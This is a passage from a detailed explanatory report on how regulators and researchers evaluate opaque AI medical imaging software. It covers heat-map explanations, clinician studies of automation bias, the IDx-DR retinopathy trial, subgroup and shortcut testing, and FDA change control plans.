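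| Bottom right | 2 | 5 | 0.0 | 0 |

The software stretches this grid over the scan and colours it, so the doctor sees a bright patch at the top left and a faint one below it.

The map shows roughly where the evidence for pneumonia was. That can be enough to expose a crude mistake, such as a model that relies on a ruler at the edge of a photograph. But the top right cell, which counted against pneumonia, and the bottom right cell, where evidence for and against cancelled out, both look blank. The map also doesn't show what the network found at the top left, which could be an edge, a cloudy patch or something no doctor has a name for. And because software often rescales the colours so that the strongest cell is brightest, weak evidence can look as vivid as strong evidence.

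Averaging the gradients is also a choice. The gradient in map A's bottom right cell was only 0.2, but Grad-CAM gave that cell the same weight of 0.5 as the rest of the map. A related method, LayerCAM, uses each cell's own gradient, so it can produce a different picture from the same network and scan.

### Four tests for an explanation

In draft guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to test their explanation features but doesn't say how. Four FDA scientists have suggested a method, which they say is not FDA policy. Their paper, *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), proposes testing an explanation for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order.

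A consistent explanation stays about the same when the image changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as a slight shift because the patient moved. The manufacturer alters images in such ways and measures how well the old and new heat maps agree. One measure is intersection over union, the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights. If each map highlights 10 squares and they share 6, the score is 6 divided by 14, or 0.43.

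To test plausibility, the manufacturer compares the map with what an expert would point to, such as a radiologist's outline of the lesion. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites a 2022 benchmark in which Saporta and colleagues tested seven heat map methods on chest X-rays. All seven, including Grad-CAM, were significantly worse than radiologists at locating the findings. That result alone doesn't show whether the maps misrepresented the models or the models relied on the wrong areas.

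A heat map's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model used. One test is to scramble the model's learned parameters and make the map again. The map should change, because the model has lost what it learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, failed this kind of check. According to Elangovan and Ting, it behaved like an edge detector, drawing outlines that didn't depend on the model. A manufacturer can also delete the highlighted area and see whether the model's output changes, or try the explanation method on a simple model whose workings are already known.

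Testing whether an explanation is useful requires people. Medical professionals do the task with and without the explanation, and the manufacturer checks whether they are more accurate or faster with it.

An explanation can easily pass one test and fail another. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed model that uses patient information in the background of the image to separate sick patients from healthy ones. A map that highlights this information has high fidelity but low plausibility. A method that highlighted the lungs in every chest X-ray would probably be consistent and plausible but would have no fidelity.

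The researchers ran the first three tests, but not the one for usefulness, on a model that looks for breast lesions. They used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion, so that they knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose without exposing anyone. The heat maps shifted noticeably when the dose changed or the image was rotated, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the model to see which ones matter, was more plausible and more faithful than Eigen CAM, which summarises the main patterns in the feature maps.

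Lago and colleagues set no pass marks, because acceptable scores depend on the task. They want clinicians to see only explanations that have passed the first three tests, which saves clinicians' time. But a map that correctly shows a model relying on a shortcut will look implausible, so a manufacturer following this order could reject it as a bad explanation when it is evidence of a bad model. Testing fidelity before plausibility would avoid this.

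### A new method needs new tests

Passing these tests with one method is only weak evidence of passing them with another. Elangovan and Ting trained three neural networks to sort chest X-rays into five categories, including pneumonia and tuberculosis. They made heat maps at two points in training and measured how much the maps overlapped, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly both times.

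| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 had the most stable ones under Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.720 to 0.404 when the researchers switched methods. This could not have been predicted from the networks' accuracy, since all three had an AUC above 0.99.

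Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the model and the explanation method together. They want manufacturers to name the method in their submissions and to revalidate the explanations if the method changes. Otherwise a company could try several methods and report the one with the most flattering results.

The experiment covers only two closely related methods, and ResNet50V2 came last with both, so some of the stability probably comes from the network. The advice still seems right, but it arguably doesn't go far enough, because even the most stable pair's maps changed after further training on images the network already got right. A manufacturer that retrains its model should check the explanations again even if it keeps the same method.

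### Clinicians and the biased model

None of this shows whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. The best-known experiment on that question is *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023), which involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Six of the cases came with AI predictions. According to The Hospitalist, a trade publication, 226 of the clinicians were randomly assigned to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

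Some of the predictions came from reasonably accurate models, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, including one that rated pneumonia likely if the patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heat maps over the chest X-ray. For the age-biased model, the heat maps highlighted features well away from the lungs, such as low bone density.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. Three of the percentage-point changes in the table below come from the same source. The fourth, for biased models with heat maps, comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

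| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased models were faithful and plainly showed that the models were using the wrong parts of the image, but the clinicians still lost about nine points of accuracy. The researchers concluded that the explanations had not helped the clinicians recover. In Jabbour's view, an explanation helps only if the clinician understands both the explanation and what it implies about the model.

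The participants were answering a survey, and they were general hospital staff rather than radiologists. People who work with heat maps every day might do better. But the result is directly relevant to the independent-review criterion in the US exemption.

### What later experiments add

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed studies up to November 2025 and found a large gap between what clinicians think of explanations and how explanations affect safety. The table counts only studies that measured the outcome directly.

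| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived clinical utility | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety, including automation bias | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The figure for clinical decisions overstates the benefit of explanations, because some of the positive studies compared explained AI with no AI. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours correctly 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. When surgeons changed a decision because of the heat map, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

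The studies are also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated most of them at high risk of bias. The better studies had less encouraging results. Emergency doctors who saw Grad-CAM maps while treating real patients with suspected COVID-19 did not change their diagnoses. In a 2025 study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations reduced accuracy.

Some studies have found that explanations themselves help. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, published in 2025, reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. But individually, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

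The largest recent experiment, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), tested written explanations. In it, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked alone, and the others had help from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, in one of three formats: a bare answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than those given bare answers.

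It isn't clear that the explanations caused this. GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave only an answer (75%). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although this left fewer cases to compare. They did find a benefit in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the model was correct.

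Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time when it came as a bare answer. When the model gave a list of five diagnoses and the first was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. The model erred on different cases in each format, so the comparison is rough. Still, the result is the opposite of what FDA assumed about lists and single answers in 2022.

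Citations may be even riskier. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the bad advice 92% of the time without a citation and 35% of the time with one. The answers with citations may have differed from the others in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole effect. Still, these physicians seem to have treated the presence of a source as a reason to stop checking, and FDA's guidance on exempt software strongly emphasizes sources that clinicians can look up.

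*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change the share of wrong advice they overrode (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them).

Experience seems to offer some protection against automation bias. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. Explanations increased this bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

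### Do explanations give false assurance?

In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), 65% of residents and 79% of senior radiologists said that a model should provide heat maps. Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), and 88% thought it important that AI explain its diagnosis. Half of the participants also trusted false diagnoses, across all the kinds of explanation tested.

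Critics warn that an explanation makes a clinician more confident in the output, whether or not the output is right. A hospital or regulator may then count the explanation as a safeguard and worry less about errors. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* makes this case and argues for relying instead on verification, which means checking whether the output is correct.

If a model is usually right, an explanation that makes doctors follow its advice more often will raise their average accuracy, even if they can't tell good advice from bad. This would explain the gain with the reasonably accurate models in Jabbour's experiment. But a safeguard has to work when the model is wrong, and there is little evidence from the experiments that heat maps or written reasoning do. The critics are right about that, but that doesn't mean explanations are useless.

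One reply is that explanations are more useful to developers than to clinicians. A clinician sees one heat map at a time, with a patient waiting, while a developer can look at hundreds. If the maps keep highlighting bones in a model meant to examine lungs, the shortcut is hard to miss, and the developer can fix it, for example by collecting more varied training data. Lago and colleagues say that developers generally want explanations for debugging. This is plausible, and a reviewer at FDA or a notified body could use heat maps in the same way. However, Lago and colleagues did not test how many shortcuts developers find or miss this way.

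Another reply is that people need reasons to contest a result. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten UK radiologists rated explanations as useful for confirming or challenging a simulated system's assessment of how far lung cancer had spread, but the study's main measure was their willingness to adopt the system. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* comes closer to measuring whether explanations help people challenge a result. Its participants became less confident when the AI was wrong, and their confidence fell more with explanations (0.154) than without (0.056), but the results were too uncertain to be sure of the difference. A patient or lawyer who challenges a decision months later has more time than a doctor on a ward, and a heat map that highlights the collarbones would be good evidence for them. None of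 these experiments covers that situation.

Heat maps may also be the wrong kind of explanation. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues found more consistent benefits from examples, such as similar past cases, and from explanations that use clinical concepts. In one study, 16 clinicians improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when shown similar cases. In another, ten clinicians made better decisions when they saw arguments both for and against a diagnosis. The reviewers think these formats work because they make people compare. In one study of prostate scans, radiologists rated heat maps and similar methods poorly, while another group reported good results with concepts like those radiologists use in their reports.

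The evidence for these alternatives is thin. The review's strongest result for examples comes from a study of 118 people who were not medical experts, and the study mainly measured trust, understanding and satisfaction. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a contrary result from 2024, in which Prinster and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to image features than with ones that compared the image to typical examples.

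A final option is to use models that need no separate explanation. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* gives linear regression and decision trees as examples, because a clinician can trace how they turn inputs into outputs. It notes that such models usually perform worse on images, where the important patterns are complex.

As a compromise, an opaque model can find or measure something that a doctor can check, and a simple rule can do the rest. ContaCT already works roughly this way, except that the specialist can't see which vessel the software traced or where it calculated that the dye stopped.

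## Performance testing in place of explanation

If explanations rarely help clinicians catch a model's mistakes, the model's error rate matters more. FDA judges opaque devices mainly by this rate. To measure it, the manufacturer establishes patients' conditions by other means, runs the software on the same patients, and counts the errors.

IDx-DR is one of the clearest examples. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. An assistant at a family doctor's practice photographs both eyes, and within seconds the software reports that it detected more than mild retinopathy, that it did not, or that the images aren't good enough. No doctor has to look at the photographs. FDA authorized IDx-DR in April 2018, making it the first AI system allowed to diagnose on its own in any field of medicine, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues'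 *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018).

### What the law requires

IDx, the manufacturer, used the De Novo route, so FDA created a new device type, retinal diagnostic software, with its own special controls. eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* gives the text. Every manufacturer of this type of software must provide:

- a "full characterization of technical parameters of the software, including algorithm(s)";
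- clinical tests of performance "under anticipated conditions of use";
- sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with "confidence intervals for each performance metric";
- data on how much the results vary with the user and the camera;
- a training programme for users, and a test of whether it works;
- labelling that summarises the results, describes the patients tested and warns against using the software to look for other diseases.

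These are binding requirements, unlike the recommendations in FDA's 2025 draft guidance. None requires the software to give a reason for a result. They also set no minimum sensitivity or number of patients, so FDA has to judge case by case whether the test results are good enough.

### The IDx-DR trial, step by step

The software's intended use determined whom IDx had to test, and where. IDx wanted to sell it to primary care practices, for use with one model of camera on adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It therefore enrolled 900 such adults at 10 US practices in 2017. The practices' own staff, none of whom had photographed an eye before, took the photographs after four hours of training.

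IDx then needed a reference standard, which FDA defines in its draft as the "best available representative truth" about each patient. Certified photographers used a different camera to take wider, three-dimensional photographs of each participant's eyes. They also took scans that showed the thickness of the retina. At a specialist centre in Wisconsin, three readers who never saw the software's answers graded the photographs on an established severity scale, and the majority decided. This is a demanding standard. In earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, ophthalmologists who examined patients directly found only 33% to 73% of the cases that the scale identifies.

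IDx locked the software before the trial and hired another company to hold the software, images and results until the data were final. This was meant to keep the test data away from IDx's developers, as FDA's draft recommends, and was an important safeguard because IDx was paying for the trial.

In Appendix C of the draft, FDA recommends fixing the study protocol and analysis plan in advance, even for a study of old scans, because a manufacturer that has seen the results can choose the most favorable analysis. It also recommends comparing the performance goal with the end of the confidence interval, not with the estimate. FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But according to Abràmoff and colleagues, the trial's formal test was easier, because the data only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and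 a specificity below 77.5%.

The software and the Wisconsin readers both produced a usable result for 819 participants:

| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The raw sensitivity was 87.4% and the raw specificity 89.5%. Partway through the trial, IDx began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. The main analysis adjusted specificity for this and gave a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Specificity passed whether judged by the estimate or by the lower end of its interval. Sensitivity easily passed the 75% test, but its interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not show that sensitivity is above 85%. Abràmoff and colleagues' statement that the software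 exceeded the 85% endpoint is true only of the estimate.

The software detected everyone with the more severe grades of retinopathy but missed 3 of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

Missing results can hide failures, so IDx also calculated a worst case. Forty people had no usable grade from the readers. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, above the 75% threshold. For another 33 people the software gave no usable result, and 10 of them had the disease. Counting those 10 as missed would lower the raw sensitivity to 83%. Under the labelling, practices should retest or refer such patients, so they should still reach a specialist if staff follow these instructions.

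In a separate study, IDx tested whether the software gives the same answer twice. Three operators with two cameras photographed 24 people ten times each. For 23 of the 24, every usable result was the same.

### What FDA asked about the algorithm

FDA wrote in its summary that IDx had fully characterised the software, including the algorithms that check image quality and look for disease. FDA's only published comment on the logic of these algorithms is that the software can analyse "specific disease features that are important to a retina specialist". FDA did not name these features.

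Abràmoff and colleagues describe software with separate detectors for the typical signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Most of the detectors are neural networks, and another trained model combines their findings into one answer. A reviewer could understand the overall design, but not how a network recognises bleeding. The person using the software sees only the answer.

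FDA also listed the risks of this type of device and the measures that control them, and explaining individual results is not among those measures. The measures against wrong results caused by algorithm failure are clinical testing, software checks and a protocol for technical changes, plus labelling when the wrong result is a missed disease.

Knowing the software's design was still useful, because a trial mainly provides evidence about the kinds of patients in it. Only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, too few to show whether the software works equally well for them. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that the signs of retinopathy are the same in every ethnic group, so software built to detect those signs is less likely to be biased. This argument doesn't replace a test, but it gives some reason for confidence where the trial has little data. The design also suggests why the software raised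 more false alarms in people under 65. Younger retinas often have a shiny membrane that can look like fatty deposits.

### Testing clinicians with the software

IDx could test its software on its own because nobody has to interpret the photographs. Most imaging software advises a clinician, and FDA says the main evidence for software that aids decisions is typically a reader study. In a reader study, clinicians interpret images with and without the software, and the manufacturer compares both sets of answers with the reference standard.

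Suppose radiologists find 80 of 100 cancers on their own and the software finds 85. Together they might find 92 if they tend to miss different cancers and the radiologists follow the software when it is right. They might find only 78 if the radiologists stop looking carefully whenever the software flags nothing. The software's accuracy alone can't show which will happen.

Reader studies have weaknesses too. The participants know they are being studied, no patient suffers if they are wrong, and the cases usually include far more disease than clinicians see on a normal working day. A better average can also hide harm in the cases where the software is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians did worse in those cases than they did unaided. A useful reader study would report those cases separately.

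*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract information from the FDA's summaries of 1,227 AI devices. Only 27% of the summaries mentioned testing the human and the software together. Some of the other devices may not need this testing, since not all AI software advises a clinician.

### Subgroups and discarded images

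Good overall performance can hide poor performance in one group of patients. If software finds 76 of 80 cases in one group and 14 of 20 in another, its overall sensitivity is 90%, but it misses 30% of cases in the smaller group. FDA's draft therefore recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment. But a group doesn't have to be large enough for a firm conclusion unless the manufacturer makes a claim about it. In the example, the true sensitivity in the smaller group could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

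Published studies rarely report the software's accuracy for different demographic groups. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review from June 2026, covers 545 validation studies of radiology products. Researchers reported the number of patients by age, sex, or race or ethnicity in 392 of them, but also gave the software's accuracy for those groups in only 77. In the other 315, they evidently had the demographic data but either didn't do the analysis or didn't publish it.

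Manufacturers can also improve their test results by having the software reject difficult images. In Appendix C, FDA describes two phone apps that detect a skin disease with the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more photographs as poor quality. Suppose the less strict app analyses 100 cases of the disease and finds 85. The stricter app rejects 10 of those cases, of which the model would have found only 2. It therefore finds 83 of 90, which gives it a sensitivity of 92%, compared with 85% for the other app. FDA recommends reporting how many images the software rejects, and recalculating the results with every rejected image counted as an error.

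### What happens in a clinic with less disease

A test can be just as accurate in a new clinic and still give many more misleading results, because its positive predictive value depends on prevalence, or how common the disease is there:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose that two clinics each test 1,000 people with software whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%:

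| | 20% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| Correct positives | 180 | 9 |
| False positives | 80 | 99 |
| Positives that are correct | 69% | 8% |
| Negatives that are correct | 97% | 99.9% |

FDA's summary for IDx-DR gives a positive predictive value of 73%, but the extra recruitment of high-risk patients raised that figure. Among the 500 analysed participants whom IDx recruited in the ordinary way, 97 (19%) had more than mild retinopathy. At that prevalence, the adjusted sensitivity and specificity imply that about 69% of positive results are correct. In a practice where 5% of patients had it, about a third of positive results would be correct.

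This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. A clinic with fewer cases may also have milder ones, which are easier to miss.

### Accuracy that rests on a shortcut

Software can also do worse in a new hospital because it learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. FDA gives the example of a dataset in which all the patients with the disease were imaged on the same machine.

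Suppose a cancer centre and a screening clinic each supply 1,000 scans, and 600 of the centre's scans and 50 of the clinic's show a tumour. A model that only recognised the centre's scanner, and labelled the centre's scans positive and the clinic's negative, would find 600 of the 650 tumours. It would have a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 70%, even though it couldn't recognise a tumour. New scans from the same two places would give similar results.

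Separating the results by site would expose the problem, because the model flags everyone at the centre and nobody at the clinic. Testing at a third hospital would also expose it. FDA recommends both checks, and neither requires understanding the model. But both fail if the shortcut is present at every site, as the rulers beside melanomas might be. Knowing a model's inputs can then help researchers decide what else to test, such as the effect of the antibiotic orders in Epic's first sepsis model.

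Accuracy can also fall because the first test was too easy. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues think sensitivity was lower in the trial probably because newly trained staff took the photographs, the reference standard used better images than the software had, and the patients were a less selected group. A company that stopped at the laboratory test would have told doctors that the software misses 3% of cases, when it missed about 13% in the trial.

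### How much testing devices get

Few devices get a trial like IDx-DR's. Li and colleagues found that about 10% of FDA's summaries mention a prospective study, and this share has hardly changed. In a prospective study, researchers collect new data instead of using old records. The share of summaries that mention testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. Overall, 54% mention some kind of clinical testing. These figures are approximate, because the language model agreed with human readers only about 80% to 95% of the time on these questions.

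Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device that FDA had authorized by December 2025:

| Evidence found | Devices, out of 1,357 |
|---|---|
| Registered trial | 34 |
| Results posted in the trial register | 12 |
| Peer-reviewed publication of the trial | 12 |
| Trial of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or serious illness | 3 |

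The paper's title claims more than the study shows. The researchers found trials mainly through links on FDA's summary pages, and they acknowledge they could have missed unregistered studies and manufacturers' private ones. But even if ten times as many devices had been tested on patient outcomes as they found, that would be only about 2% of the total. The researchers also didn't compare AI devices with other devices, so the study doesn't show that AI devices are tested on patient outcomes less often.

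A device without an outcome trial may still have been tested. The IDx-DR trial, for example, measured accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight. Most of the 34 registered trials also measured accuracy or something similar.

In Europe, about a third of the CE-marked radiology products that Antonissen and colleagues checked had no peer-reviewed evidence, and software that analyses tissue samples has less. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*, a 2024 review, found that only 42% of 26 approved products had a peer-reviewed study that tested them on outside data. About two-thirds of the studies that described their scanners had used only one, so those studies can't show whether the software works with another.

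Performance testing is a good substitute for explanation mostly in principle, because for many devices the public can't tell whether the manufacturer tested them well.

### How thin evidence passes from device to device

Abulibdeh and colleagues blame part of this on the 510(k) route, which lets gaps in evidence spread through chains of predicates. For example, FDA might clear a product tested on 200 old scans from one hospital. A competitor could then get clearance by showing that its product is similar to that one, and a third company could do the same by comparing its product with the competitor's. All three would be on the market without anyone having tested them on new patients.

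Accuracy could also decline with each successive product. If reviewers accept each product as equivalent when it is two percentage points less accurate than its predicate, the fifth successor could be ten points less accurate than the original. The decline would be hard to notice if each company tested its product on different scans. FDA's draft recommends testing a diagnostic device and its comparator on the same patients, which would help if the comparator is the predicate.

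Special controls can require every manufacturer to supply its own clinical data instead of relying on an earlier device's. FDA cleared EyeArt, another retinopathy test, through 510(k) in 2020. Innolitics lists it under the regulation that FDA created for IDx-DR, so EyeArt had to meet the same special controls. Digital Diagnostics, which now sells IDx-DR, ran a new prospective trial at eight practices for a version with a cheaper handheld camera (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*). *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a competing test, with more than 1,200 patients.

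### Are opaque devices like drugs that nobody understands?

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although nobody knows exactly how it works. They rely on trials showing that it helps. Defenders of opaque software argue that software shouldn't have to meet a higher standard.

I think this is a good argument for IDx-DR. IDx tested it on the intended patients, in the intended settings, against criteria set in advance. There is also good evidence that finding retinopathy early prevents blindness, so an accurate test is very likely to help. Accuracy alone would be a weaker argument for software that detects glaucoma because, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, there is no such evidence for finding glaucoma early.

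The comparison with drugs fails for most AI devices because the maker of a new drug has to show that the drug itself works, usually in large randomised trials, while most AI devices reach the market by resembling an earlier product. Generic drugs are a closer parallel, because they also rely on trials of the original. But a laboratory can confirm that a generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, whereas two neural networks with the same intended use may have nothing else in common.

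Drug trials measure what happens to patients, while an accuracy test measures only the software's output, not what the clinician does with it. A model's input also changes with the scanner and the person operating it, whereas a pill is the same in every hospital. This second difference is a matter of degree, since drugs also work less well in some patients than in others.

Software is easier to test than a drug in one respect, because a hospital can run it on thousands of stored scans from its own patients and count the mistakes before any doctor relies on it. Such a test is also much faster than a trial. Speed matters because a manufacturer may have replaced the software by the time a trial ends, as Abulibdeh and colleagues point out.

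The drug comparison therefore supports using opaque software that has passed tests as rigorous as a drug's, but not clearing software because it resembles a device that nobody tested properly.

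## Controls after approval: planned changes, monitoring and incident reports

Testing measures how one version of a device performs with particular patients and equipment. After approval, the manufacturer may retrain the model, and a hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating different patients. Regulators review the manufacturer's changes, increasingly in advance. For changes at hospitals, they rely mainly on people noticing and reporting problems, which works badly when software fails by giving a plausible wrong answer.

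### Approving changes in advance

In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k), or a supplement to its PMA, before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its model every few months could need a new submission each time. According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA proposed an alternative for machine learning in 2019, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without another submission.

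The guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which reissues a final text from December 2024. FDA recommends a plan in three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It says how often updates will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether they will reach every customer or only some sites.
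2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers the new data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and the way updates reach users.
3. The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers what happens when all the changes are in place together.

The guidance is non-binding, but manufacturers must follow the authorized plan. A manufacturer that departs from the plan would generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

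These controls don't depend on anyone understanding the model. FDA wants manufacturers to justify changes to a neural network's architecture, but it relies mainly on tests and pass marks set in advance. Its long list of questions for the protocol doesn't include whether a heat map still works after retraining, although Elangovan and Ting's experiment suggests that manufacturers should check this.

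### A retrained alarm

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and the ECG and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original's.

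FDA does not specify the numbers. Suppose the original model catches 90% of unstable patients and the retrained model is allowed to catch up to five percentage points fewer, which sets a minimum of 85%. The manufacturer tests the retrained model on 400 new unstable patients and 1,000 stable ones. It catches 356 of the 400, or 89%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85.6% to 91.7%. It gives false alarms for 150 of the stable patients, compared with 200 for the original. The whole confidence interval for sensitivity is above the minimum, and the drop in false alarms is too large to attribute to chance. The manufacturer can release the update, change the labelling, tell users and keep the records.

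With only 100 unstable patients, the same 89% result would have an interval of about 81.4% to 93.7%, and the update would fail. The manufacturer would then have to record the failure and could not release the update. It could repeat the test only if it traced the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original and the one just before it. The comparison with the original matters more over time, because if each version only had to come within five percentage points of the previous one, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 86% to 82% without any version failing.

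A manufacturer that tests ten versions of a model on the same 400 patients and keeps the version that scores best has partly fitted the model to those patients. FDA asks how the manufacturer will prevent this but doesn't prescribe a method.

### Where a plan stops

A plan can't change what the device is for. In FDA's example, the retrained alarm can predict instability before it begins, but the manufacturer needs a new submission to claim this ability because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

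FDA treats a skin lesion program similarly. The manufacturer may add two smartphones whose cameras meet the specifications in the plan. It may not switch to a thermal camera or sell a version directly to patients. In a third example, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but also needs a new submission, because it had to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

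The FDA will also consider plans for models that update themselves automatically. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go, and recommends that they discuss these plans with the agency first.

FDA considers a device's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as part of its decision about the device. *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that each plan must have a title and version number, and that FDA may authorize a device without its plan if the agency and the manufacturer can't resolve the plan's defects. Revising a plan later usually requires another submission.

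A company that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version FDA authorized, without any changes later made under the plan. This prevents unreviewed updates from becoming the benchmark for other devices. An updated version can become a predicate once FDA clears it in a later 510(k).

### Planned changes in the EU

The MDR has no equivalent. A manufacturer has to tell its notified body about a planned substantial change and wait for approval, which can take very different lengths of time. In April 2026, the European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation laying down certain uniform quality management and procedural requirements* (2026) proposed maximum times: 30 days to review the change, 90 more if it needs further assessment, and 20 to issue the paperwork. The total is 140 days, not counting up to five pauses while the manufacturer answers questions.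 If a review took that long, a company that retrains every quarter would have its next version ready before the notified body had finished reviewing the previous one.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify device law would bring the EU's rules on device changes closer to those of the US. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) explains that notified bodies would sort changes into those a manufacturer can make without telling them, those it must report but can make without approval, and those that need approval. The manufacturer and notified body could also agree on a change control plan. In the US, such a plan is part of a government authorization, while the EU plan would be an agreement with a private body that the manufacturer pays.

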